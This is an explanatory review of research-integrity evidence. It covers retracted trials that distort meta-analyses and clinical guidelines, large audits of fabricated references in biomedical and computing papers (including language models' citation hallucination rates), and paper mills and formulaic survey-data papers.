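They conclude that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average and that each contaminated review contaminates almost three guidelines. The totals give somewhat lower averages. Only 312 of the 1,330 trials appeared in any of the meta-analyses, and 847 reviews divided by 312 trials is 2.7. Dividing 157 guideline documents by 68 reviews gives 2.3. Both are minimums, because some reviews contain several retracted trials and a guideline may use several of the reviews, so "about three" could still be right.

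The average of three reviews per trial shouldn't be multiplied by the average of three guidelines per review. That would give nine guidelines per trial, a figure that He, Zhai and Zhang (2025), in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, warn against treating as a direct measure of harm. The guideline average applies only to the 68 reviews with badly distorted results, which are 8% of the 847. The whole search found one guideline document for every two trials that had entered a meta-analysis, or about one for every eight retracted trials.

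Others have already misreported these numbers. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, write that 1,330 retracted trials contaminated the meta-analyses, but the correct number is 312. The French drug bulletin Prescrire reports that the direction or significance of the results changed in about 25% of the meta-analyses. The correct figure is 20.6%. The 25% may come from adding 8.4% and 16.0%, which double-counts the meta-analyses where both changed.

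Retracted trials are also spread unevenly among authors, which averages don't show. In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026) found that six people had coauthored 290 of the 1,330 trials. Three of the six worked in anaesthesiology, the field of the droperidol trials. Journals took a median of 16 months to retract the other trials but 14 years to retract those by the six, which gave reviewers far longer to include them. A newly fabricated trial that a journal retracts within a year or two will probably be included in fewer reviews than average.

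### A citation is not a recommendation

A guideline panel can cite a distorted review without relying on the distorted part. The Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia's 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cites the review with the droperidol comparison. Xu and colleagues note in their table of examples that the panel did not use that result, but the guideline still counts among the 157 documents.

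Another result from that review is more closely connected to the same guideline. Eight trials had compared dizziness with droperidol and with placebo, giving a risk ratio of 1.01. All eight are now retracted, so the review has no evidence left on whether droperidol causes dizziness. The guideline panel had written that the safety of anti-nausea drugs was well established, partly because "valid meta-analyses" had summarised the data. But that statement covers all such drugs and many side effects, so losing one comparison does not overturn it.

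A 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility is harder to judge. The panel advised against using letrozole and related drugs alone, saying they offered no benefit over clomiphene. In a review the panel cited, women on letrozole had an average of 0.40 fewer dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg, but the difference was not significant. With one retracted trial removed, they had 0.20 more, a significant difference. This goes against the panel's reasoning, but follicles matter only as a step towards pregnancy, and a panel that looked at pregnancies or births might have given the same advice.

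He and colleagues note that panels also consider how certain the evidence is, other outcomes and patients' values. They suggest that a distorted result matters more when it concerns deaths or serious illness than when it concerns a substitute measure. Xu and colleagues did not ask panels to reconsider their advice, so no one knows how many of the 157 documents would change. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out guidelines in other languages and those whose panels used a retracted trial directly rather than through a review.

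### Other studies of reviews and guidelines

In 2025, Graña Possamai and colleagues at CRESS, a French epidemiology research centre, did a similar recalculation for 50 reviews in leading general medical journals. When they repeated 166 meta-analyses without the retracted studies, statistical significance changed in 11% and the effect size changed by at least half in 19%, but 96% of the new estimates stayed inside the original confidence intervals. Xu and colleagues found broadly similar rates, with 16.0% changing in significance and 15.7% in size.

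The CRESS team also read the abstracts, which are closer to what a doctor would take away from a review. Retracted studies had made some result in the abstract incorrect in 68% of the reviews, but the findings would have changed in a clinically meaningful way in only 14%.

Fanelli, Wong and Moher reached a milder conclusion in an earlier study, *What difference might retractions make?* (2021). They recalculated 50 meta-analyses from across the sciences and judged the overall harm to knowledge to be "contained". Pooled effects tended to be slightly smaller without studies retracted for problems with their data or results, and slightly larger without studies retracted for other reasons. These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because some meta-analyses can shift a lot even when the average shift is small, and a small shift can change whether a result is statistically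 significant.

The studies agree more clearly that many reviewers fail to check for retractions. In the VITALITY sample, 324 of the 847 reviews (38.3%) were published after at least one trial they pooled had been retracted. The share was lower in the French sample (13 of 50), perhaps because leading journals check more carefully. Fanelli and colleagues examined 156 meta-analyses that cited a study at least a year after its retraction. In 74, the citation was only background. Of the other 82, only 21 explicitly excluded the study because of the retraction, while at least 33 pooled it.

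Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) also examined guidelines in *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*. In the published version, they found 525 systematic reviews and 62 guidelines that cited retracted trials, and 43% of these documents had appeared after the retraction. Of those later documents, 127 used the trial as evidence without any caution, and none of the 127 was subsequently corrected. Publication delays do not explain this well, because in the preprint's smaller sample the median gap between the retraction and the review or guideline was 871 days, more than two years. Kataoka and colleagues did not test whether any conclusions would change without the retracted trials.

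These researchers all started with retracted studies and looked for reviews or guidelines that used them, so their results don't show how common the problem is among reviews and guidelines in general. Two other teams started with reviews or guidelines and looked for retracted studies in them. Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, checked the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines. They found 179 that cited a paper within five years after its retraction and 107 that cited one even later, together at most 1.4% of the guidelines. They read 42 of the citations closely, and none acknowledged the retraction. Some of the 42 were background, while others supported recommendations.

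Zaw, Heathers and Meyerowitz-Katz (2026), in *Research integrity within systematic reviews*, searched 9,323 Cochrane reviews for studies by authors with at least 24 entries in the Retraction Watch database. Only 32 reviews (0.3%) had pooled such a study. The search matched authors by name, so it probably included some innocent people with common names, and it covered only the most prolific offenders. Still, the result suggests that known bad papers affect a small part of the medical evidence, though they can change a review's conclusion where they do appear.

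### Trials that journals have not retracted

Journals retract or flag only some unreliable papers. Lyu and colleagues cite an assessment of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews, in which 24 trials raised some concerns and six raised serious concerns. Journals had retracted or published a warning about only two of those 30.

Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested what happens when reviewers exclude doubtful trials without waiting for a retraction. They checked 206 studies from reviews of COVID-19 treatments for retraction, advance registration, ethics approval, and plausible authorship, methods and results. Journals had retracted only eight, but just 57 passed every check. The team then recalculated 20 meta-analyses using only the trials that passed. The interpretation changed in nine, mostly because the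 confidence intervals widened or no trials remained. The direction of the effect rarely changed.

In one review of ivermectin, 12 trials together suggested that the drug halved deaths, with a risk ratio of 0.50 and an interval from 0.28 to 0.88. Only one trial passed the screening, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 8.05, which is compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm. Most of the excluded trials had not been registered in advance, and many others had unclear ethics approval. These are reasons for doubt, but not evidence that someone invented the data, so the recalculation probably removed sound trials too.

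A single doubtful trial can also distort a much larger body of evidence. Many guideline panels recommend fluoxetine as the first drug to try for depression in children and adolescents. They rely on two network meta-analyses, which combine direct and indirect comparisons of treatments. For example, if drug A works better than drug B, and B works as well as placebo, then A should work better than placebo. Both analyses estimated fluoxetine's advantage over placebo at 0.51 standard deviations. A later Cochrane analysis estimated it at about 0.20, which is too small to matter to patients by Cochrane's criteria.

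Lyus, Naudet and colleagues (2026), in *A Re-Appraisal of Three Network Meta-Analyses to Explain the Discrepancy in Findings*, traced the disagreement to one trial with 40 patients. The trial compared fluoxetine with nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, and reported a difference of more than four standard deviations. The largest effect in a major analysis of antidepressants for adults was 0.48. Because other trials had found nortriptyline little better than placebo, the implausible result made fluoxetine look far better than placebo in the indirect comparison through nortriptyline. In the earlier of the two analyses, fluoxetine's estimated advantage over placebo was 0.26 in trials that compared them directly and 1.40 in the indirect comparison.

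When Lyus and colleagues removed the trial, the results of both analyses came close to Cochrane's. Lyus and colleagues do not prove that anyone fabricated the trial's data, and the journal that published the trial has not retracted it. *The Lancet* rejected their manuscript, arguing among other things that the finding would have little impact on the overall conclusions. Yet the corrected effect is less than half the size the guideline panels relied on. Xu and colleagues would have missed this case for two reasons: they examined only retracted trials, and they left out network meta-analyses.

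## Audits of references to papers that do not exist

A fabricated reference contains no results, so researchers can't measure its effect by recalculating a meta-analysis, as they do with retracted trials. It is easier to recognise than an invented trial, though, because researchers only have to check whether the cited paper exists. In 2026 two teams each checked the reference lists of about 2.5 million papers. Their totals differ widely but contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues estimated that four large collections of papers would take in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, in a letter to *The Lancet*, identified 4,046 over a little more than three years.

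### Measuring the rise in unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from papers that appeared between 2020 and August 2025. Three of their four sources are preprint servers: arXiv, mainly for physics, mathematics and computing; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth is PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, from which they took a 10% sample.

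Their software looked up the title of each reference in an index built from two large scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. Most of the failures they inspected were websites and other non-academic sources, or titles the software had extracted wrongly. A language model removed the non-academic sources and extracted the remaining titles again, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team then searched for those in Google Scholar.

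Some references that still had no match were real, and Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide which. They compared the unmatched share with its level before 2023, when few authors could have got references from a chatbot:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3%, whatever caused the original 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues applied the same principle using a regression instead of a single subtraction. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022, then began to rise, and rose fastest from the middle of 2024.

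| Collection | Papers checked | References checked | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central is so much larger that it accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total. The figure of 146,932 for the year assumes that the trend up to August continued until December.

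The method is accurate only if ordinary matching failures stayed as common as they were before 2023. An excess of 0.27 percentage points is small enough that a modest rise in these failures could produce part of it, for example if authors began to cite more new preprints that the databases had not yet indexed. Such failures probably don't explain most of the excess, because it appeared in all four collections even though the references were obtained differently from each. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have higher shares of fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers.

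Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The software compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes as a real reference. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so the estimate may miss the fabricated references that have been copied most often.

### Identifying fabricated references one by one

The *Lancet* audit began after a chatbot added a reference to a nonexistent paper to a journal commentary. Topaz, who studies AI in health care, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, about using the chatbot to polish the commentary. Topaz knew that chatbots make things up and checked the references, but missed the fake one, which the journal's editor then queried.

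beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces much of the letter, including the method. Topaz and colleagues took the papers in PubMed Central's open-access section from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references. They kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed gives each paper it indexes. For each one they retrieved the record belonging to that number and compared it with what the reference said.

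Where the two disagreed, software first removed extraction errors. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then set aside real titles that authors had shortened. For example, one reference to a study of depression and anxiety in "young adults with ID" gave a loose version of a real title about people with intellectual disabilities. The team searched PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases for the remaining references, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had it.

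Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and put its precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in every hundred references it calls fabricated are not. At that rate, roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 would be fabricated. The team did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches. In *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026), Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, says that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods.

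Even so, papers with at least one fabricated reference became much more common. In 2023 the team found one such paper in every 2,828. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and between 1 January and 18 February 2026 it reached one in 277.

*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (CIDRAP, 2026) gives fabrication rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These rates appear to count affected papers, since the whole sample averages 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. Reviews have longer reference lists, as Topaz pointed out to 林, so a reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in any other paper. Topaz added that authors often use AI to summarise large numbers of studies, which is most of the work of writing a review.

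Topaz also warned that fabricated references in reviews would pass into systematic reviews and then into guidelines, though they could enter only as support for background statements, not as data.

### Why the two counts differ

Over the whole three-year period, Topaz and colleagues found one fabricated reference in every 24,000 they checked, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025, 65 times as high. Their estimate of the number of fabricated references in that month alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in all three years.

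Part of the gap arises because the *Lancet* average includes 2023, when fabricated references were still rare. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly one reference in 7,700 (0.013%) was fabricated. The other team's rate is still about 20 times as high.

The restriction to references with a PubMed identifier probably explains much of the rest. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference can carry one only if a language model or an author attached another paper's number to it, or if software at the publisher or the archive matched it to the wrong record. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suspects the software, since few journals ask authors for these numbers. Most fabricated references would therefore have no identifier and fall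 among the 28.5 million that Topaz and colleagues left out. The letter describes these as mostly websites, books and other sources that PubMed doesn't index, but nobody checked them for fabrications.

At Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%, 10,000 biomedical papers with about 51 references each would contain some 1,370 fabricated ones. Topaz and colleagues found 51 fabricated references. If all the others were among the excluded references, about 1.1% of the excluded references would have to be fabricated. That is high, but lower than the 1.91% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for all references on SSRN.

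The two teams also use different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it failed every test, and each test could wrongly clear a fabrication, so their *Lancet* count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues based their estimate on the rise in unmatched references and did not have to prove that any particular one was fabricated. Their estimate can therefore include fabrications that no one could confirm individually, along with any increase in ordinary errors. It is more useful for judging the total number of fabricated references, even if drift has inflated it somewhat. Both teams found that the sharpest increase started in mid-2024, which Topaz and colleagues note is about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have come through peer review.

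### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with papers from the same field and month, adjusting for the likelihood that each unmatched reference was an ordinary error. In many fields, the last author leads the team. Last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than the comparison group on arXiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

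By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output, which had grown 1.93-fold on arXiv and 3.13-fold on SSRN relative to the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI lets inexperienced or careless researchers produce many papers quickly. The figures are consistent with that, but researchers who had published little by 2022 and had a paper in 2025 were likely to be publishing more anyway.

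Many fabricated references name people who do not seem to exist. Their listed authors were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher. Those who did match tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors listed in comparable real references. Men's names were also somewhat more common. A likely reason is that prominent researchers' names appear most often in the training data. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors, which suggests that language models supplied some of those too.

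Most affected papers contain very few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1 points. Topaz and colleagues found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, of which 2,564 had one or two and 246 had three or more.

One exception is a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine after bladder removal, in which 18 of the 30 references that Topaz and colleagues checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the narrow topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. In another case, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers that one surgical journal published within a year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues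 consider this pattern typical of a paper mill.

The problem is harder to contain because the false references are spread thinly across papers. A reader who finds 18 false references will distrust the paper, but one false reference among 50 real ones gives no such warning. However, most references in an affected paper are real, so someone who copies a few will usually avoid the false ones.

### Getting past moderators and reviewers

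Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the share in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references. The rejections kept about a fifth of all fabricated references off the server, and the other 78.8% were posted.

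The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references survived into journals. The sample excludes rejected manuscripts, so it misses any fabricated references that journals kept out by rejecting the paper. However, some of the 14.7% that disappeared were probably lost when an author cut or rewrote a passage, without anyone noticing the false reference. The two percentages come from different servers and stages, so multiplying them would not give an overall leakage rate.

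A journal's standing offers limited protection against references to papers that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by scientific impact and found clearly lower rates of these references in the top tenth and clearly higher rates in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate fluctuated between 0.11% and 0.24% with no consistent relation to impact.

Reviewers' accounts help explain why so many fabricated references get through. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied retracted trials) surveyed 94 researchers, mostly in computing. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fabricated reference in a submission. Among all respondents, 41.5% said they pasted ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. The survey was small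 and voluntary, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures could well be worse.

### Audits of conferences in computing

In smaller audits, people can check every suspicious reference by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match. The researchers then searched for the cited works themselves and confirmed fabricated references in only 295 (10%) of the flagged papers. They confirmed fabrication in 5% of papers with one unmatched reference and 77% of papers with four or more.

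The number of papers confirmed to cite non-existent work rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the sample, where most of the affected papers had passed review for the main conference or its companion volume, not for the workshops. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at ACL 2026, another of these conferences, found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

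In computing education the numbers are much lower. For *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references in papers published since 2021 and checked 464 suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main annual symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

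Only 13 of the 30 were complete inventions. The other 17 combined the title of a real paper with false details, always including at least some invented or wrongly credited authors. One reference credited a paper on AI code generation to three well-known researchers who had not written it. Both large audits would normally miss these references because their titles belong to real papers. If such references are as common elsewhere as in this small sample, counts based on titles include fewer than half of the references with invented details.

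Three audits that covered the same AI conference, NeurIPS 2025, show how much the definition of a fabricated reference matters. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the conference's papers and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 66 of those references as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counted references to real papers with substantially wrong author lists, and found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of papers. Xu and colleagues studied eight AI and computer security conferences, including NeurIPS. Their software compared titles, and people reviewed everything it flagged. Across all eight conferences, 1.61% of the 2025 papers had at least one invalid reference.

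In the same study, 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024 contained a reference that was untraceable or had a seriously wrong title. Some of these errors predate chatbots. For example, a 2022 security paper cites an article that the named conference never published. This supports Zhao and colleagues' decision to subtract a baseline. Without one, Xu and colleagues' 2025 figure would make AI look responsible for about twice as many affected papers as the increase over earlier years suggests.

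Automated counts that nobody checks can go badly wrong. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17.0% of 5,514 references in AI survey papers could not be traced. By İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of these were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases, and even those might include reports and web pages that the databases don't cover. İlter later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

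A few of these false references appeared in more than one paper. One of the NeurIPS fabrications, a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, had already appeared in an early version of a preprint by other researchers, who later corrected it. Ansari thinks a language model learned the reference from that preprint, but an author or a search tool could equally have copied it. Sakai and colleagues found that at least two papers cited a non-existent paper that had its own Google Scholar entry.

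The most-copied error that Xu and colleagues found is a wrong title for a real paper, the one on a well-known method called AugMix. Sixteen papers in their sample cite it under that title. The source was probably the "cite" button on a conference website, which supplied the wrong title. As with the non-existent article on scientific writing, which came from a template, the error seems to have spread more through a shared source than through copying from paper to paper.

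### How often models make up references when asked

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 language models, most of them released in 2025, for references in 40 areas of computing. Of the 331,809 usable references they received, 50.3% matched no real paper. The rate ranged from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for one from Tencent. Topaz and colleagues found a similarly wide range when they tested 26 models in biomedicine.

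References with recent dates were the least reliable. Of those dated 2000, 27.6% were fabricated, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Models' training data contains few recent papers. Niimi's finding about citation counts is also consistent with this pattern, since new papers have had little time to be cited.

Switching on web search made no consistent difference in this experiment, but Xu and colleagues used an intermediary service that may not have activated the models' full search tools. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the companies' own search tools. They gave the models the easier task of supplying the full reference for a real paper that was named in the request. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely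 correct. Accuracy on details was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones, so the models seem to rely on what they learned in training even when they can look a paper up. Most of these mistakes would still leave the paper traceable, but they produce the kind of hybrid reference that Denny and colleagues found.

Comparing these rates with the 0.27% in PubMed Central gives a rough idea of how often authors cite a model's references without checking that the works exist. If the models used in 2025 made up half of their references, then about 0.5% of published references came unchecked from a model, and half of those were real papers that the author probably had not read. If better models made up only 5%, unchecked references from models would have to be 5.4% of all references to produce the same number of fabrications, and nearly all of them would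 be real papers. Better tools could therefore reduce fabricated references while authors cite more papers that they have never opened.

### Intent, harm and unsupported citations

These researchers cannot tell from a reference list why it contains a fabricated reference. Practical Neurology lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes of those that Topaz and colleagues found. Topaz told Retraction Watch that in many of the papers with one or two fabricated references, the authors had probably made an honest mistake by not verifying a tool's output. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author may not have used AI, since a reference manager can import a false entry from a database.

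The counts also give all fabricated references equal weight. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* analysis "simplistic" for this reason. Suppose an author cites the invented velotrine trial by Hartmann, Osei and Lindqvist for the statement that migraine is common. The statement is true without the reference, so deleting it would fix the paper. If the author cites the same trial as the only evidence for a dose, the recommendation has no support. Telling these cases apart requires reading the sentence around each reference, and neither of the large audits included that step.

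Hosseini regards fabricated references as the "tip of the iceberg" and inaccurate or biased citations of real papers as the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues also describe unsupported citations as more common than fabricated ones and harder to detect. Older research supports this. Baethge and Jergas found that 8.0% of medical quotations were seriously wrong, about 30 times the share of references found to be fabricated in PubMed Central. But people made most of those errors without AI, and the audits do not estimate how many unsupported citations language models have added.

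### Government reports, consultancy reports and court filings

Fabricated references have also turned up in documents that no academic audit covers. Ansari mentions corrections to a US government report on children's health and a refund of 98,000 Australian dollars by the consultancy Deloitte, both after false citations came to light. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases that embarrassed governments. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) reported a similar failure by another large consultancy, KPMG. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fabricated references in a World Bank paper on obesity. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm admitted that AI had caused errors in a court filing. They expect such errors to be more common in government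 and legal documents than in science, because those documents go through fewer checks. That is plausible, but these are individual cases that someone happened to notice, so they can't show how common the errors are. In court, at least, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation, whereas a policy report may have no such reader, and officials can act on it without opening its sources.

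## Papers and data fabricated with AI

A search can expose a fabricated reference, but exposing fabricated findings requires showing that the research did not happen as described, often without access to the raw data. So nobody has counted AI-fabricated findings the way researchers counted fabricated references in the large audits. Researchers have instead counted papers that resemble known fakes, papers that follow a formula, and papers that contain words typical of chatbots.

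None of these features proves that the findings are false. One researcher may have used a language model to translate an honest study into English, and another may have published a quick analysis that adds almost nothing but uses real public data.

### How paper mills work

Paper mills sell authorship of manufactured articles to researchers who need publications for their careers. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026) explain in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that the first and last places in the author list cost the most, and that the price rises once a journal has accepted the article. Both have edited a pharmacology journal, and companies have repeatedly offered one of them large sums to publish a series of papers. Some mills advertise authorship, and according to the review *How to fight fake papers* (2024), the researcher Abalkina searched for articles in which a Russian mill had offered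 authorship for sale and traced 451 papers possibly linked to it.

A mill also needs journals that will accept its papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for cooperation between authors and editors at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor of each article. They tested whether each of 18,329 editors had accepted more articles that were later retracted, or criticized on the comment website PubPeer, than chance would explain. They also looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to such editors.

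They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. In one group, editors from four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another. Once the journal became suspicious, it may have checked the articles these editors handled more closely, which would raise their share of retractions, but that doesn't explain why editors in that group chose one another.

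Richardson and colleagues also mapped 2,213 articles linked by duplicated images. The articles fell into clusters from the same few publishers and years, as one would expect if paper mills produce articles in batches from a shared set of images. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles. Nearly 98% of the articles appeared before 2022, so mills were mass-producing papers before ChatGPT existed.

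When a citation index drops a journal for poor standards, companies that guarantee publication can switch to other journals. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to track one such company, ARDA. The list of journals in which it guarantees publication grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and included an HIV care journal that published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus indexed 39 of the journals on the 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. ARDA replaced dropped journals with others.

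Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from experts' lists. The number of such articles has doubled about every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubles every 15 years. The researchers acknowledge that part of the growth may come from more people looking for fakes.

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to distinguish the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles from those of presumably genuine ones. They then used it to search for unreported paper-mill articles among 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 261,245 papers (9.87%). The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s, and it passed 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact.

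Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 30% of the papers the model flagged would be genuine. In their two tests, the model caught 87% of paper-mill articles. It wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine articles in one test and 1% in the other. Correcting the flagged share of 9.87% for these errors gives a true share of roughly 7% to 10%. Even that may be too high, because the genuine papers in the tests came mostly from elite journals and from countries with few known fakes, and the model may wrongly flag ordinary papers more often. For science as a whole, Zimmer and Bousquet put the share at about 2%, or 60,000 articles a year.

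### What AI changes in the costs

A paper mill has to pay for writing, for data or images, and sometimes for access to a journal. AI makes the writing much cheaper. Zimmer and Bousquet report that mills used to employ people with doctorates to prepare articles and now also have AI write them.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) had language models reword published analyses of a US health survey into three "new" manuscripts with altered numbers. Each manuscript took about two hours to produce and typically two more to check by hand. A leading plagiarism detector found overall similarity of 14% to 26%, with no single source above the usual warning level of 5%. The test covered only three manuscripts, and Maupin and colleagues do not suggest that these would get past a careful editor or reviewer.

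Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review stays expensive. This is nearly true of the cost of writing the text, but a paper mill still has to get the paper accepted, and AI does not make it cheaper to bribe an editor. Cheap manuscripts do let a mill submit many more papers and tolerate a high rejection rate, which shifts the burden to editors and reviewers.

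AI may help paper mills more by hiding their work than by saving them money. Older mills probably filled in templates, changing the gene or cancer type but keeping the sentences, and the repetition exposed them. A language model can word every manuscript differently. In Scancar and colleagues' data, flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Mills may have switched from templates to AI-written text that the screening model doesn't recognise. But journals may also have become better at rejecting fakes, and PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

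### Formulaic papers from a US health survey

An author who wants a quick publication can use real public data instead of inventing them. US researchers interview and examine around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) and record hundreds of variables. Anyone can download the data and analyse them with ready-made software. An author can pick one possible cause and one illness, test whether they are associated, and write up the result.

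Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 such papers published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. An average of four a year appeared up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by the October cutoff.

Testing one factor at a time produces false results, because about one in 20 tests of factors with no real connection will look significant by the usual standard. Twenty-eight papers linked depression to factors ranging from blood cadmium to poor dental health. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests, only 13 of the links remained significant. The true number of tests was probably higher, because researchers rarely publish the links they looked for and failed to find, so even 13 may be too high. A link that fails the correction is unproven but may still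 be real.

Authors also chose which years of data to use. Of 14 papers on one marker of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years, usually without explanation. An author can try several periods and report the one that gives a significant result.

It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the increase. The yearly count had already risen eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Suchak and colleagues do not attribute any individual paper to a mill. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) calls such submissions formulaic and low-value, which seems accurate when the data are real.

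The evidence of AI use is stronger for near-duplicate papers. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that tested the same factor against the same condition as another paper. In a single year, six papers linked kidney disease to the same diet and lifestyle score. The number of redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Coincidence would explain some of the rise, since doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could match, but it would not explain a 17-fold increase. Maupin and colleagues see no plausible explanation except paper mills selling the same study to different customers. Yet they concede that one cannot tell from the papers alone whether a mill produced them or a researcher who used AI to enter an unfamiliar field.

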